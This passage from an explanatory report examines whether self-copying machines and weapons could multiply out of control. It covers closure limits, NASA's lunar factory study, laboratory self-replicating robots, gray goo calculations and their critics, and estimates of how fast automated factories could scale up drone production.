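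Closure by mass, the share of a robot's mass that the fleet can make itself, is a poor guide to how much the fleet depends on outside supplies. A fleet that can make all of a 10-kilogram robot except a 20-gram computer module has 99.8% closure, but it still can't copy itself once the supply of modules stops. Higher closure also makes the remaining supplies easier to smuggle, since the modules for 1,000 robots would weigh 20 kilograms and fit in a suitcase. Export controls have already failed to keep Nvidia's small computers out of Russian drones, so cutting off chips may slow copying less than the percentages suggest.

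The last few percent of closure are hard to reach partly because they take disproportionately more raw material. The NASA team calculated that a lunar factory copying itself would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory to get past 90% closure. Complete closure took 45 kilograms for a design restricted to 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements in the team's model of American industry. Rare elements account for the difference, because a factory may have to process a huge amount of soil to get a few grams of one of them.

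Parts raise a similar problem. Each machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own, and some of those will need further machines. If every part calls for r new parts on average, a factory that starts with n parts ends up with

n × (1 + r + r² + …) = n / (1 − r)

provided r is below 1. With r at 0.5, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000. With r at 0.9 it grows to 10,000, and at 1 or above it never ends. The list must end somewhere, because the factories of the United States, taken together and with people to run them, can build more factories. But Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the smallest self-sufficient set of machines remained unknown.

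Chips add more than any other part to the list of things a self-copying machine must make. Freitas and Merkle put the mass of a chip-making machine at roughly 35,000 times the mass of the chips inside it. To make its own chips, a fleet would also have to reproduce the chip plant, along with the purified gases, lenses and clean rooms it depends on.

Motors are hard for a machine to copy because they need magnetic material, fine insulated wire and bearings, each made by a different trade. Gears are hard because a machine with slightly rough gears tends to cut rougher ones, and the error grows with each generation unless something corrects it. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, suggests symmetrical parts as one remedy, because symmetry gives a built-in check on whether a part has come out right.

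Alex Ellery, a space engineer, proposes building self-replicating machines without chips. His design would 3D-print electric motors and vacuum tubes, which early computers used as switches, and build everything else around them. That could considerably raise closure, the share of its own parts a machine can make. But a vacuum-tube computer small enough to fit on a robot could at best steer a mining cart. It could not recognize a tank in a video image, so a weapon that chooses its own targets would still need chips, which are the hardest part to copy.

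### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed design for a self-copying factory came from a 1980 NASA summer study at Santa Clara University in California. The team imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt the soil into basalt slabs, and mining robots would dig around the edge and haul soil in. One part of the factory would separate the soil into its elements, another would cast and cut parts, and a third would assemble them into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply 1.7 megawatts. The seed would spread over a disc 120 metres across and take a year to set up. It could then build a copy of itself in a year.

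The 100-ton and one-year figures were both assumptions. Freitas, who co-edited the study, and Merkle explain that the team chose 100 tons because NASA could plausibly launch that much and earlier studies had arrived at similar figures. The team chose one year on similar grounds. Nobody had added up how long the machines would take to make each part, so forecasts based on the one-year copying time rely on a guess.

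The 90 to 96% closure range in the report comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. The NASA team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, but allowed some of the instructions to come from Earth. On paper, it reached that goal for materials by avoiding designs that needed exotic elements. The seed design included a seven-ton chip plant. The team never tested any of this in hardware, and it conceded that importing the last 5 to 10% might be cheaper.

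Later designers have mostly taken that advice. In 2012 Philip Metzger and three NASA colleagues proposed, in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, starting with machines that cannot fully copy themselves. People on Earth would operate them by remote control, and each generation would make a larger share of the next. As little as 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years might be enough. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms that could reproduce about 70% of its mass and would carry its microchips from Earth. They rejected printing electronics on board because the printers weigh more than the whole craft.

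### What engineers have built

The geneticist Lionel Penrose made very simple copying machines in the late 1950s. He cut plywood into shapes with hooks and notches and shook them in a tray. Loose pieces jostled without joining. When he added a pair already hooked together, it tilted neighbouring pieces so that they hooked together into more pairs of the same kind. The pairs copied their own arrangement, but Penrose had cut every piece and supplied the energy by shaking.

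Robots came next. Freitas and Merkle write that Jackrit Suthakorn's first self-copying robots, built from LEGO, needed a person to control them and fixtures around them to hold parts in place. By 2004, LEGO robots could copy themselves on their own. One kind had four components, which the robot found by following tracks on the floor.

In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University used motorised cubes about 10 centimetres wide that gripped each other with magnets. A stack of four cubes built a copy of itself by bending over, setting down its top cube, and stacking new cubes on it. A robot can't reach over another of its own height, so the half-built copy bent down to help finish itself. The copying took about two and a half minutes. People kept the feeding points stocked with cubes, each with its own motor and processor. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological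 Soft Robotic Systems* (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017) describes this as a common arrangement, in which a new module appears at a dispenser whenever a robot takes one.

Self-copying is a greater achievement when a robot starts with simpler parts. Chirikjian, who had worked on the LEGO robots, defines the degree of self-replication as the complexity of the whole machine divided by that of its most complex part. The fuse robot would score barely above 1. He puts the artificial copiers built so far at perhaps tens or hundreds, and a bacterium, which starts from small molecules, at perhaps millions. Processors keep the robots' scores low because a chip is a part that already took a whole chip plant to make.

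3D printers start from simpler material. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath began the RepRap project in 2005 to design a printer that could print its own parts, and in 2008 one of the printers made a set for a second machine. It printed about half of the parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and put the printer together. RepRap was better than the Cornell cubes at making parts but far worse at assembling them.

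The copies that look most like reproduction came from living cells. Xenobots are clusters of frog cells, less than a millimetre across, that swim by beating tiny hairs. Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard and colleagues showed in 2021 that xenobots could replicate, although Gershenson and Čejková (2021) had written earlier that year in *Artificial Life* that they could not. The team put clusters of about 3,000 cells in a dish with loose frog stem cells. The clusters pushed the loose cells into heaps, and in about five days the larger heaps grew into swimming clusters that could make heaps of their own. The line usually died out within a generation or two, but C-shaped parents, a shape found by computer search, kept it going for up to four.

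Unlike machine parts, frog cells already contain the equipment to build more cells, so the parent clusters only had to sweep together stem cells, which could form new clusters on their own. People also had to supply fresh stem cells for each generation.

More recent work has moved from copying to growth. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots from battery-powered bars that stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres and have a magnet at each end. A single bar can only crawl back and forth. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape and folded into a pyramid. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope. In another test, the robot dropped a bar with a dead battery and replaced it with one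 it had found.

A person steered all of this from a keyboard. Folding the flat shape into a pyramid took many attempts, and the team kept adjusting the ledge and obstacle that the robot folded itself against. No pyramid formed in 2,000 computer simulations where the bars moved at random. The team still concluded that the bars could "grow" without guidance, given more time, but its evidence was a success achieved under human control.

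In one of these experiments, a robot came close to copying itself. The robot, a pyramid with a walking stick, sat on a platform, reached down through a slot, and lifted the middle of a flat arrangement of six bars until they closed into a second pyramid. With the final set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. To match the first pyramid, the second would still have to find a seventh bar to use as a walking stick.

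When one of these robots absorbs another, however, the total number of bars stays the same. People have to make each new bar, using materials that cost more than $200. If the robots in a fleet grew only by absorbing each other, the fleet would end up with fewer, larger robots.

### The Navy's "breeding robots"

Fabbaloo's *Wanted* (2011) reported that in March 2011 the US Navy invited small businesses to propose swarms of tiny manufacturing robots. Each robot would repeat one simple job, such as placing a piece, printing ink, removing material or joining two components. Together, the robots would make materials and assemble components at the same time, using building blocks a few thousandths of a millimetre across or smaller. According to Popular Science's *The Navy Wants a Swarm of Semi-Autonomous Breeding Robots*, the Navy wanted robots that could make more robots.

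In the passages of the request that journalists quoted, the Navy asked for "new materials and components", not for robots that build other robots. Ackerman, in *No the Navy Is Not Trying to Start the Robot Apocalypse*, mocked the idea of an uprising but interpreted the request as allowing for products that included other robots. A likelier use, which Popular Science also described, was making spare parts on board a ship far from port.

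To copy itself, a swarm would have to make every kind of robot it contains, as well as whatever powers and directs them. A swarm that prints a pump valve has not done this, however small and numerous its robots are. In von Neumann's terms, the Navy asked for a constructor but not the copier, the controller or the tape that describes the swarm.

There was still some truth in the headline. Von Neumann's constructor can build anything its tape describes, so giving it a description of itself is a small step. The more kinds of things a real swarm could make, the more of its own parts it could make. A flexible enough factory could start copying itself after somebody loaded a new file, with no change to its hardware. The Navy's micro-robots would have been a long way from that point, since they would have had to make their own motors and circuits to copy themselves.

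### From a laboratory to a field

The NASA team listed steps towards a factory that could copy itself anywhere. The first was a machine that duplicates itself from finished parts and subassemblies. Machines at later steps would start from feedstock such as metal bars, and then from raw materials. The self-copying robots built so far are at the first step, and a weapon that multiplied in the field would have to be several steps further on.

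A robot copying itself in the field would first have to find its parts. Laboratory robots find theirs in known places, but parts in a field could be in any position, and there might be none. Chirikjian uses entropy to measure how much information a robot needs to locate a part and determine its orientation. If a part is equally likely to be in any of W arrangements, its entropy is log₂ W bits. A part in a fixed slot has W = 1 and an entropy of zero. A cube-shaped part that may lie in any of 1,000 spots, facing any of 24 ways, has W = 24,000 and an entropy of about 14.6 bits. If the cube looks the same from every side, the entropy drops to about 10 bits. The robot must gather this information with its sensors for every part of every copy, while moving over ground it may be unable to cross. On plain carpet, the triangular robot built by Wyder and colleagues moved only about a sixth as far per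 step as a simulation had predicted.

Power is a harder limit. NASA's design needs 1.7 megawatts for a year to make 100 tons of factory, or about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At that rate, a 10-kilogram robot would need about 1,500 kilowatt-hours to make one copy from soil. Ten square metres of ordinary solar panels in a sunny place would take about five months to collect that much energy, and would weigh about ten times as much as the robot. A robot that only assembled finished parts would need very little energy, but someone would have to deliver the parts.

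Control may be the obstacle that shrinks fastest. Borgue and Hein thought in 2020 that existing AI could not run mining, manufacturing and repair without people, and AI has improved a great deal since. But even with better software, a robot would still need equipment such as a furnace and a chip plant to copy itself.

Wrecked machines are the best source of hard-to-make parts in a war zone, since a crashed drone holds motors, a battery and sometimes a computer. The robots that absorb others can only use bars identical to their own, so they couldn't use these parts. A scavenger would have to identify unfamiliar parts, test them, and adapt its design to them, which none of the laboratory robots has done. Until one does, a field robot would have to carry its chips, like Borgue and Hein's spacecraft, and a robot that set out with 50 spare chips could have at most 50 descendants.

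## Could self-copying weapons multiply out of control?

Self-copying robots of ordinary size, built from metal, motors and chips, look very unlikely to multiply out of control. A robot that can't make its own chips stops multiplying when the chips run out. People who fear uncontrolled multiplication imagine a machine that finds everything it needs to copy itself wherever it goes. Physics does not forbid such a machine, but nobody knows how to build one.

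### From "Second Variety" to gray goo

In Philip K. Dick's 1953 short story "Second Variety", nuclear war has ruined much of the world, and the American side has sent out "claws", small bladed robots that attack anything alive unless it wears a protective tab. Automatic underground factories build the claws and design new kinds without supervision. Some look like people, such as a wounded soldier and a small boy with a teddy bear, so that real soldiers will let them into their bunkers. By the end, one of the machines is on its way to the human base on the Moon, and they have begun making weapons to use against each other. The claws do not copy themselves, but Dick warned that an army can lose control of its weapons by leaving their design and production to machines.

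Scientists took up the idea later. Freitas and Merkle say the physicist Freeman Dyson, who raised it in a 1972 lecture, was perhaps one of the first.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine in a bottle of chemicals that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours there would be 68 billion of them, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if the chemicals didn't run out long before then. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like blowing pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, and that a simple laboratory accident might be enough to start it. He called this "gray goo" to emphasize that a machine could outcompete living things without being valuable.

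In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wider public with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The Register (2000) described his main concern as destructive self-replication arising from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy thought these technologies more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction because they would not require large facilities or rare materials. He proposed that researchers "relinquish" the most dangerous lines of work. According to *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), the essay introduced many watchdog groups to the subject, and one of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

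Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wished he had picked a less catchy phrase than "grey goo", though he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks. He suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have drawn less attention. He also called the scenario an "obsolete distraction" from what people might choose to do with the technology.

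### The argument and its arithmetic

A runaway requires four things to be true of the same machine:

1. It lives on common materials, so it never waits for a delivery.
2. It finds its own energy.
3. It makes copies faster than enemies, accidents and wear destroy them.
4. It does not stop, either by its own program or on a signal from outside.

Joy's essay prompted Robert Freitas, who had co-edited NASA's lunar factory study, to put numbers on the argument. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or five trillion tonnes. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) If one kilogram of copiers keeps doubling, the number of doublings n it needs to reach that mass is

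n = log₂(5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 52

How long this takes depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time to grow from one kilogram to the mass of the biosphere |
|---|---|
| 100 seconds (Freitas's figure for the smallest workable copier) | 87 minutes |
| 1,000 seconds (Drexler's device in the bottle) | 14½ hours |
| One month | 4 years and 4 months |
| One year (NASA's assumption for its lunar factory) | 52 years |

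Halving the estimated mass of the biosphere would shorten the time to consume it by only one doubling. The early growth is also easy to miss. With a one-month doubling time, the copiers would still weigh less than a thousandth of the biosphere after three and a half years, and would consume the rest in the next ten months.

The table assumes that every copier has fresh material within reach. Copiers spreading over land would use up the material where they started, and soon only those at the edge could go on copying. If the edge moves outward at a steady speed, the area covered grows with the square of the time, which is far slower than repeated doubling. Freitas worked out that copiers drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second from a single place would take about a month to reach the whole globe, however fast they copied. Copiers released at a million evenly spaced places would need 40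 minutes.

### Energy, elements and heat

Rock contains almost no usable energy. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of it gives off less than a millionth of a watt, while the designs Freitas considered need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machine. Living things are a much better source because they supply both carbon and fuel. An average square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of biomass, which holds at least ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls there on a clear day.

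Freitas concluded that self-copying machines powered by biomass alone might be unable to turn all its carbon into copies, although the biosphere would lose the leftover carbon too. His machines consist largely of diamond-like carbon, and he adopted Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of such material would dissipate about 100 megajoules. Wood yields 19 megajoules per kilogram, so each kilogram of machine would take the energy in more than five kilograms of wood.

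Some elements would also be scarce. The designs contain 3.65% to 7.98% sulphur by weight, while the human body, which Freitas used as a stand-in for living matter, contains about 0.2%. Collecting enough sulphur might make a copier take 19 to 41 times as long to reproduce. A better design could use less, and a copier might need only one kind of material. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk could come from a simple machine that consumed a uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt, and that vehicles would carry the machine along the roads.

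Heat restricts speed more than anything else. Copiers give off heat as they build, and the Earth can only shed the extra heat by getting warmer. Its surface radiates

P = 4πR²εσT⁴

where R is the Earth's radius, T the surface temperature in kelvin, σ a physical constant and ε a measure of how well the surface radiates, which Freitas set at 0.97 out of a possible 1. In this simple model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, sunlight alone keeps the surface at about 281 kelvin. If it warms by 4°C, it radiates roughly 10¹⁶ watts more, around 500 times humanity's present energy use, and that is all the heat the copiers can release. Freitas allowed 5 × 10²³ joules for the final doubling, which gives

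5 × 10²³ J ÷ 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

Freitas chose 4°C because he thought it was near the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring. Copiers that work faster produce more heat and are detected sooner. If the surface is allowed to warm to 300 kelvin, about 19°C above the starting point, heat begins to limit the copiers' growth when their total mass reaches 50 million tonnes, only 0.001% of the biosphere. From then on they can add only a fixed number of kilograms per second, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. The last 17 doublings take about seven months.

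Very slow copiers have a different problem, because plants grow back. Freitas estimated that the copiers would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth.

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, argued in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that these figures were falsely reassuring. He pointed out that the 20-month case makes sense only if the copiers are trying to take over the biosphere unnoticed, which they could not do at any speed. He also objected to the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, since Freitas himself gave 38 for plants. If copiers needed only 10, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

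Freitas also calculated in the same paper that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he allowed for the last doubling alone. Copiers living on biomass can't release more energy than it contains, and any sunlight they used would have warmed the ground anyway, so the 20 months should be shortened to four at most. Heat still rules out the 87-minute version, because releasing 10²³ joules without bringing the surface to boiling point would take about three days. Copiers could go faster only if they wasted far less energy, and Freitas knew of no design that would achieve this.

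Freitas also considered self-copying machines that don't eat living things. One kind would grow on the sea floor, using methane and dissolved carbon dioxide. Another would cover rocks like lichen, powered by sunlight, and would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere. The hardest kind to stop would float in the air as dust, taking carbon from carbon dioxide and energy from the sun. After 1.85 days it would block 1% of sunlight, a drop Freitas thought instruments could detect, and about three and a half hours later it would block nearly all of it. After that the particles would shade each other and growth would level off.

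### An accident or an attack

Drexler's laboratory accident scenario has lost most of its support, including his own. Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living copiers. A desktop factory with tiny machines fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient. It couldn't move about or feed on natural materials, and it would not evolve through small mutations. A copier that forages needs equipment for finding, digesting and sorting raw materials, which is useless to a manufacturer who can buy purified chemicals. Manufacturers would have no reason to take on the difficult work of building one, so a runaway copier is unlikely to arise as a by-product of manufacturing.

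Freitas had reached a similar view in 2000. He thought that building a machine able to eat the biosphere would take long, purposeful effort, and that one was highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. The exception he worried about was deliberate experiments in artificial life, such as those using programs that evolve designs by trial and error.

The chemist Richard Smalley went further, arguing in *Scientific American* in 2001 that the machines were impossible because a mechanical hand made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to place other atoms precisely. Drexler replied that living cells already build complex molecules without such hands. Cells show that molecular copying is possible, but they do it in water with a limited range of materials, so they provide little evidence about whether engineers could make tough diamond copiers that can consume many kinds of material.

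The economic argument does not apply to an attacker who wants a machine that forages and spreads. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could deliberately build one, with great difficulty. They expected weapons that don't copy themselves to be a greater problem, because these would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. Most armies therefore have good reason to avoid self-copying weapons, since a weapon that might consume its owner's crops is a poor way to win territory. A group that wants indiscriminate destruction would have less reason to avoid them, but it would also be less likely to have the skill to build them.

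An attacker could also remove some natural limits, for example by starting in thousands of places instead of the single place where an accident starts. Freitas described a two-stage attack in which copiers first multiply quietly near their targets, then stop copying and switch entirely to destruction.

### Would defenders win?

Freitas thought so, provided they prepared. They could stockpile defensive machines in advance. The attacking copiers would have to reproduce and hide while the defenders only had to fight. It is also usually easier to wreck a complex machine than to build one. He expressed the balance as a simple condition. Defenders can hold a population of copiers steady if

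M_d ≥ (t_d / τ) × M_c

where M_d is the total mass of the defending machines, M_c that of the copiers, t_d the time a defender takes to find and disable one copier, and τ the time a copier takes to reproduce. If a copier takes 1,000 seconds to reproduce and a defender needs 10 seconds to deal with it, the defenders need only 1% of the copiers' mass. Once the copiers stop reproducing and start destroying, only the stockpile is still fully effective as an advantage.

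The time t_d includes the search time, which might be very long for something smaller than a grain of dust. To protect plants and animals, Freitas proposed about 10²¹ microscopic monitors, with a total volume of about 1,000 cubic metres, that would enter each of their cells about once a year. Finney objected that this defence would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the attackers in Freitas's paper are less efficient than green plants. He wrote that gray goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone built the defence.

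Freitas proposed defending against the self-copying dust by launching fine nets from a million sites, with 88 kilograms of machines at each, to sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. The sky would go from the first detectable dimming to near-darkness in only three and a half hours. He expected the nets to catch up after the dust's growth levelled off, and better dust monitors might raise the alarm earlier, but the nets would still have to be ready beforehand.

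Joy warned that a defence could itself be dangerous, because a global shield might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post by one of Drexler's colleagues at the Foresight Institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil worried that defenders might need self-copying machines of their own to fight hostile ones. If he was right, renouncing copiers would leave responsible governments without a defence, but building them would create the hazard everyone wanted to avoid. Freitas and Merkle also opposed a ban on research, because they expected it to fail and to hold back mainly the people working on defences.

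Finney's criticism is stronger than Freitas's reassurance for microscopic self-copying machines, because defending against them requires more advanced technology than attacking with them. The criticism is weak for large machines, because armies already have the radar, aircraft and explosives to find and destroy them.

### A robot that ate wood

The best-known attempt to build a foraging military robot was the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR. Robotic Technology, a small company in Maryland, developed the idea with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The robot's sensors would recognise suitable plants, and an arm would gather them and feed them into a furnace. The furnace would drive a steam engine, built by Cyclone Power Technologies, to charge the batteries. The developers estimated that about 68 kilograms of vegetation would carry the vehicle 160 kilometres.

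In July 2009 news outlets reported that the robot would eat corpses. The project description had mentioned "biomass" and other organic sources of energy, which on a battlefield could include corpses. The two companies responded that the robot would run only on plant matter, such as twigs, grass clippings and wood chips. They also pointed out that desecrating the dead is a war crime.

EATR would have met only one of the four conditions for a runaway, finding its own energy. It could not make its own parts, and the project never led to a robot in service. A robot would also need far more fuel to copy itself than to drive. If its engine turned 15% of the energy in dry wood into useful work, it would have to burn nearly two tonnes of wood to get the 1,500 kilowatt-hours needed to build a 10-kilogram robot from soil.

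### Machines of ordinary size

Robots made with present materials do worst on the first condition. Biomass could fuel them but would supply almost none of the metal they need. They could also make few of their own parts, so they would still depend on imported ones such as chips.

A growing fleet would be easy to find because of the energy it needed. If 1,000 robots of 10 kilograms each copied themselves from soil every month using solar power, they would need about 50,000 square metres of panels in a sunny place, the area of seven football pitches. Ten doublings later, they would need about 50 square kilometres. Copiers smaller than a bacterium, by contrast, can hide in soil or air.

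Slow copying also makes the robots vulnerable to ordinary losses. Suppose each robot takes a year to make one copy, and enemies, breakdowns and bad weather remove 6% of the fleet each month. After a year, fewer than half the original robots are left, so even if each has finished its copy, the fleet is smaller than it was at the start. If copying took only a month, the fleet could lose nearly half its robots each month without shrinking. But in that month the robots would have to mine and refine the materials and make and assemble all the parts, probably under fire.

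The condition that the weapons never stop copying themselves is the easiest to meet, since a programmer could leave out the instruction to stop or a fault could disable it. But if the other three conditions are unmet, a fleet that keeps copying itself soon runs out of parts.

People could provide the conditions that the machines can't meet themselves. A factory with a power line, guards and regular deliveries of chips doesn't need to find its own energy and materials or hide, and its owners can replace whatever the enemy destroys. Dick's underground factories are much closer to what engineers could build than Drexler's gray goo is, and their output would depend on how fast the owners could add more factories.

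## How fast could automated factories multiply weapons, and what would that do to the balance of power?

A country could multiply its weapons quickly without a machine that copies itself, if its robots and factories could together build more robots and factories. Two recent estimates put the doubling time of such a production base at roughly one to two years, assuming AI can do all the industrial work people do now. No country has such a base. Ukraine, whose president says it makes ten million drones a year, still assembles many of them by hand from imported parts, but its output has grown at about the estimated rate.

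### Factories that build factories

In a replicating base, one plant smelts steel, another cuts gears from it and a third winds motors. Robots assemble the parts into machine tools, trucks and more robots, which then build the next set of plants. The base has copied itself once it has two of every kind of plant, mine and power station.

If the owners use all the output to build more machines, the base grows by the same formula as a robot that copies itself, N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T), where N is now the number of machines in the base and T is the time the base takes to double.

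Automated factories can use their output to make weapons or to build more factories. Suppose an industrial base can spend a year either making 1 million drones or doubling its own size. If it makes drones for four years, its owners have 4 million. If it grows for three years and makes drones only in the fourth, they have 8 million, but they get no new weapons for the first three years. Over two years, both plans produce 2 million drones, so an army that expects war soon has no reason to expand the base first.

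Imported parts change the shape of the curve. If the parts that arrive each year are enough for only M machines, the base can't add more than M machines a year, however large it is:

machines added per year = the smaller of (0.69 × N / T) and M

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. While the base is small, only its own capacity limits growth, so it grows exponentially. Once N reaches M × T / 0.69, parts run short and the base adds the same number of machines every year. For example, a base of 1,000 machines that doubles yearly and can import chips for 50,000 machines a year grows exponentially for a little over six years, to about 72,000 machines, and then linearly. After ten years it has about 264,000 machines, compared with just over a million if chips were unlimited. If each machine also wears out after five years, the base can never exceed 250,000.

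A stockpile of chips postpones the bend, but not for long, since each doubling uses as many chips as all the earlier doublings together.

### Estimates of the doubling time

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who study the consequences of advanced AI, worked out how long today's factories take to make their own worth in new equipment. US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machinery in 2022. They added about $2.6 trillion of value, which is what their products sold for minus what they paid other firms for materials and services. (The note gives both figures in billions, an evident slip.) Hence

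5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

for the factories to produce a second set of themselves. The division leaves out the cost of labour, but Hadshar and Davidson thought that factories running day and night would more than make up for it. They also thought that very capable AI managers might cut the time by a factor of two to four. Allowing something for slow construction, they settled on about one year or less.

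The calculation overstates the doubling time by treating new plants as idle until the whole second set is finished. If each plant started producing at once and its output went into building more plants, the same figures would give 2.1 × 0.69, or about 1.4 years. But the calculation also understates the doubling time by counting only manufacturers' own capital, which leaves out the cost of doubling the mines, power stations and railways that supply them.

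Hadshar and Davidson checked the result against wages. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthened this to between one and two years, because a fast-growing fleet needs new factories and hurried building is expensive. They then shortened it to about a year, because AI would replace the human planning and design that may make up half a robot's cost. Because so many of the adjustments were by a factor of two or more, the check could have supported almost any answer from a few months to several years, and they gave it less weight. They called the whole note rough. Its main text puts the first doubling on the order of a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years".

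Later doublings of the robot fleet could be faster. Hadshar and Davidson expect costs in most industries to halve after total production has doubled between one and five times, and halving the cost of building a robot lets the fleet grow twice as fast. If costs halve after every three doublings and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. After five and a quarter years, the fleet would be 512 times its original size, compared with 38 times if every doubling took a year.

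One proposed upper bound on speed comes from living things. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so robots might eventually double in days or weeks. This comparison is weak evidence about factories, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while an industrial base has to start from ore.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, dealt with the missing mines and power stations by using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. John von Neumann, the same mathematician who described the self-copying machine, also showed how to find the fastest rate at which a whole economy can expand. In a simplified economy with a single industry, the rate is

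g = (1 − a) / b

where a is the amount of its own output the industry uses up in making one unit, and b the amount of plant it needs for each unit of yearly output. If a were 0.5 and b were 0.7, g would be about 0.71 a year. If new plant goes into use at once, growth compounds continuously, and the economy doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.97 years. The full calculation does this for all the industries at once, so that none outgrows its suppliers.

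Binder found that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of what the economy builds. Running on solar, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time towards two years.

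The agreement between Binder's and Forethought's estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both used American accounts and assumed no need for workers. Binder's estimate is still better, because it includes suppliers and does not assume any gains from brilliant AI managers.

He also answered the objection that some jobs will be hard to automate. If people must still do one task in 20, he argued, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more people, because the workers freed from the other 19 tasks can move to the last one. This holds for labour but not for parts that only a few plants abroad can make, such as chips, because freed workers can't simply start making them.

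### Growth with people in charge

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) assumed that ordinary engineers and factory workers would run the expansion of production, and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots. They estimated that in 2025 the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 570,000 robotic arms and 16 million drones. Drone output was doubling every 33 months, and robotic arm output every eight years.

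Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if demand suddenly became enormous. With unlimited funding, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more in the West. Most components are plentiful, but reducers limit humanoid production. These are precision gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The cheaper humanoid design in the study uses six reducers of one kind and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Under heavy demand, reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times in a few years, which would raise that limit. Drones depend much less on purpose-built factories, and Denain and Rivière think production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surges at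 the end of 2027.

Both sets of assumptions can start from about 26 million drones a year, the rate the world would reach at the end of 2027 on the current trend. Purely for comparison, the automated case assumes that industry becomes fully automated on that date and that drones keep a constant share of its output. The human-run row uses Epoch's range for 2030 and then returns to doubling every 33 months, which is a guess about what would follow the surge.

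| Yearly drone output | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, doubling every year | 26 million | 210 million | 27 billion |
| Automated, doubling every two years | 26 million | 75 million | 850 million |
| Human-run | 26 million | 100–200 million | 0.6–1.2 billion |

Whether the factories can copy themselves makes little difference for the first three years. After ten years, automation makes an enormous difference if the doubling time is one year, but almost none if it is two. The 27 billion drones would be more than three for every person alive. Each would need motors, magnets and chips, so a shortage of parts would probably slow growth well before 2037.

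Output of a single product can also grow much faster than the industry that makes it. Denain and Rivière expect about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Three yearly doublings would raise that to 1.6 million, but they consider 5 to 10 million plausible, because manufacturers could convert car plants and hire workers from elsewhere. Wartime governments have done this before, as when US tank output in the Second World War grew about 4.5 times in its fastest year, doubling in less than six months. Such growth lasts only while there are other factories to convert and workers to hire. Binder likewise has robot output rising from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years of automation, while electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time.

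### Who makes drones now, and how

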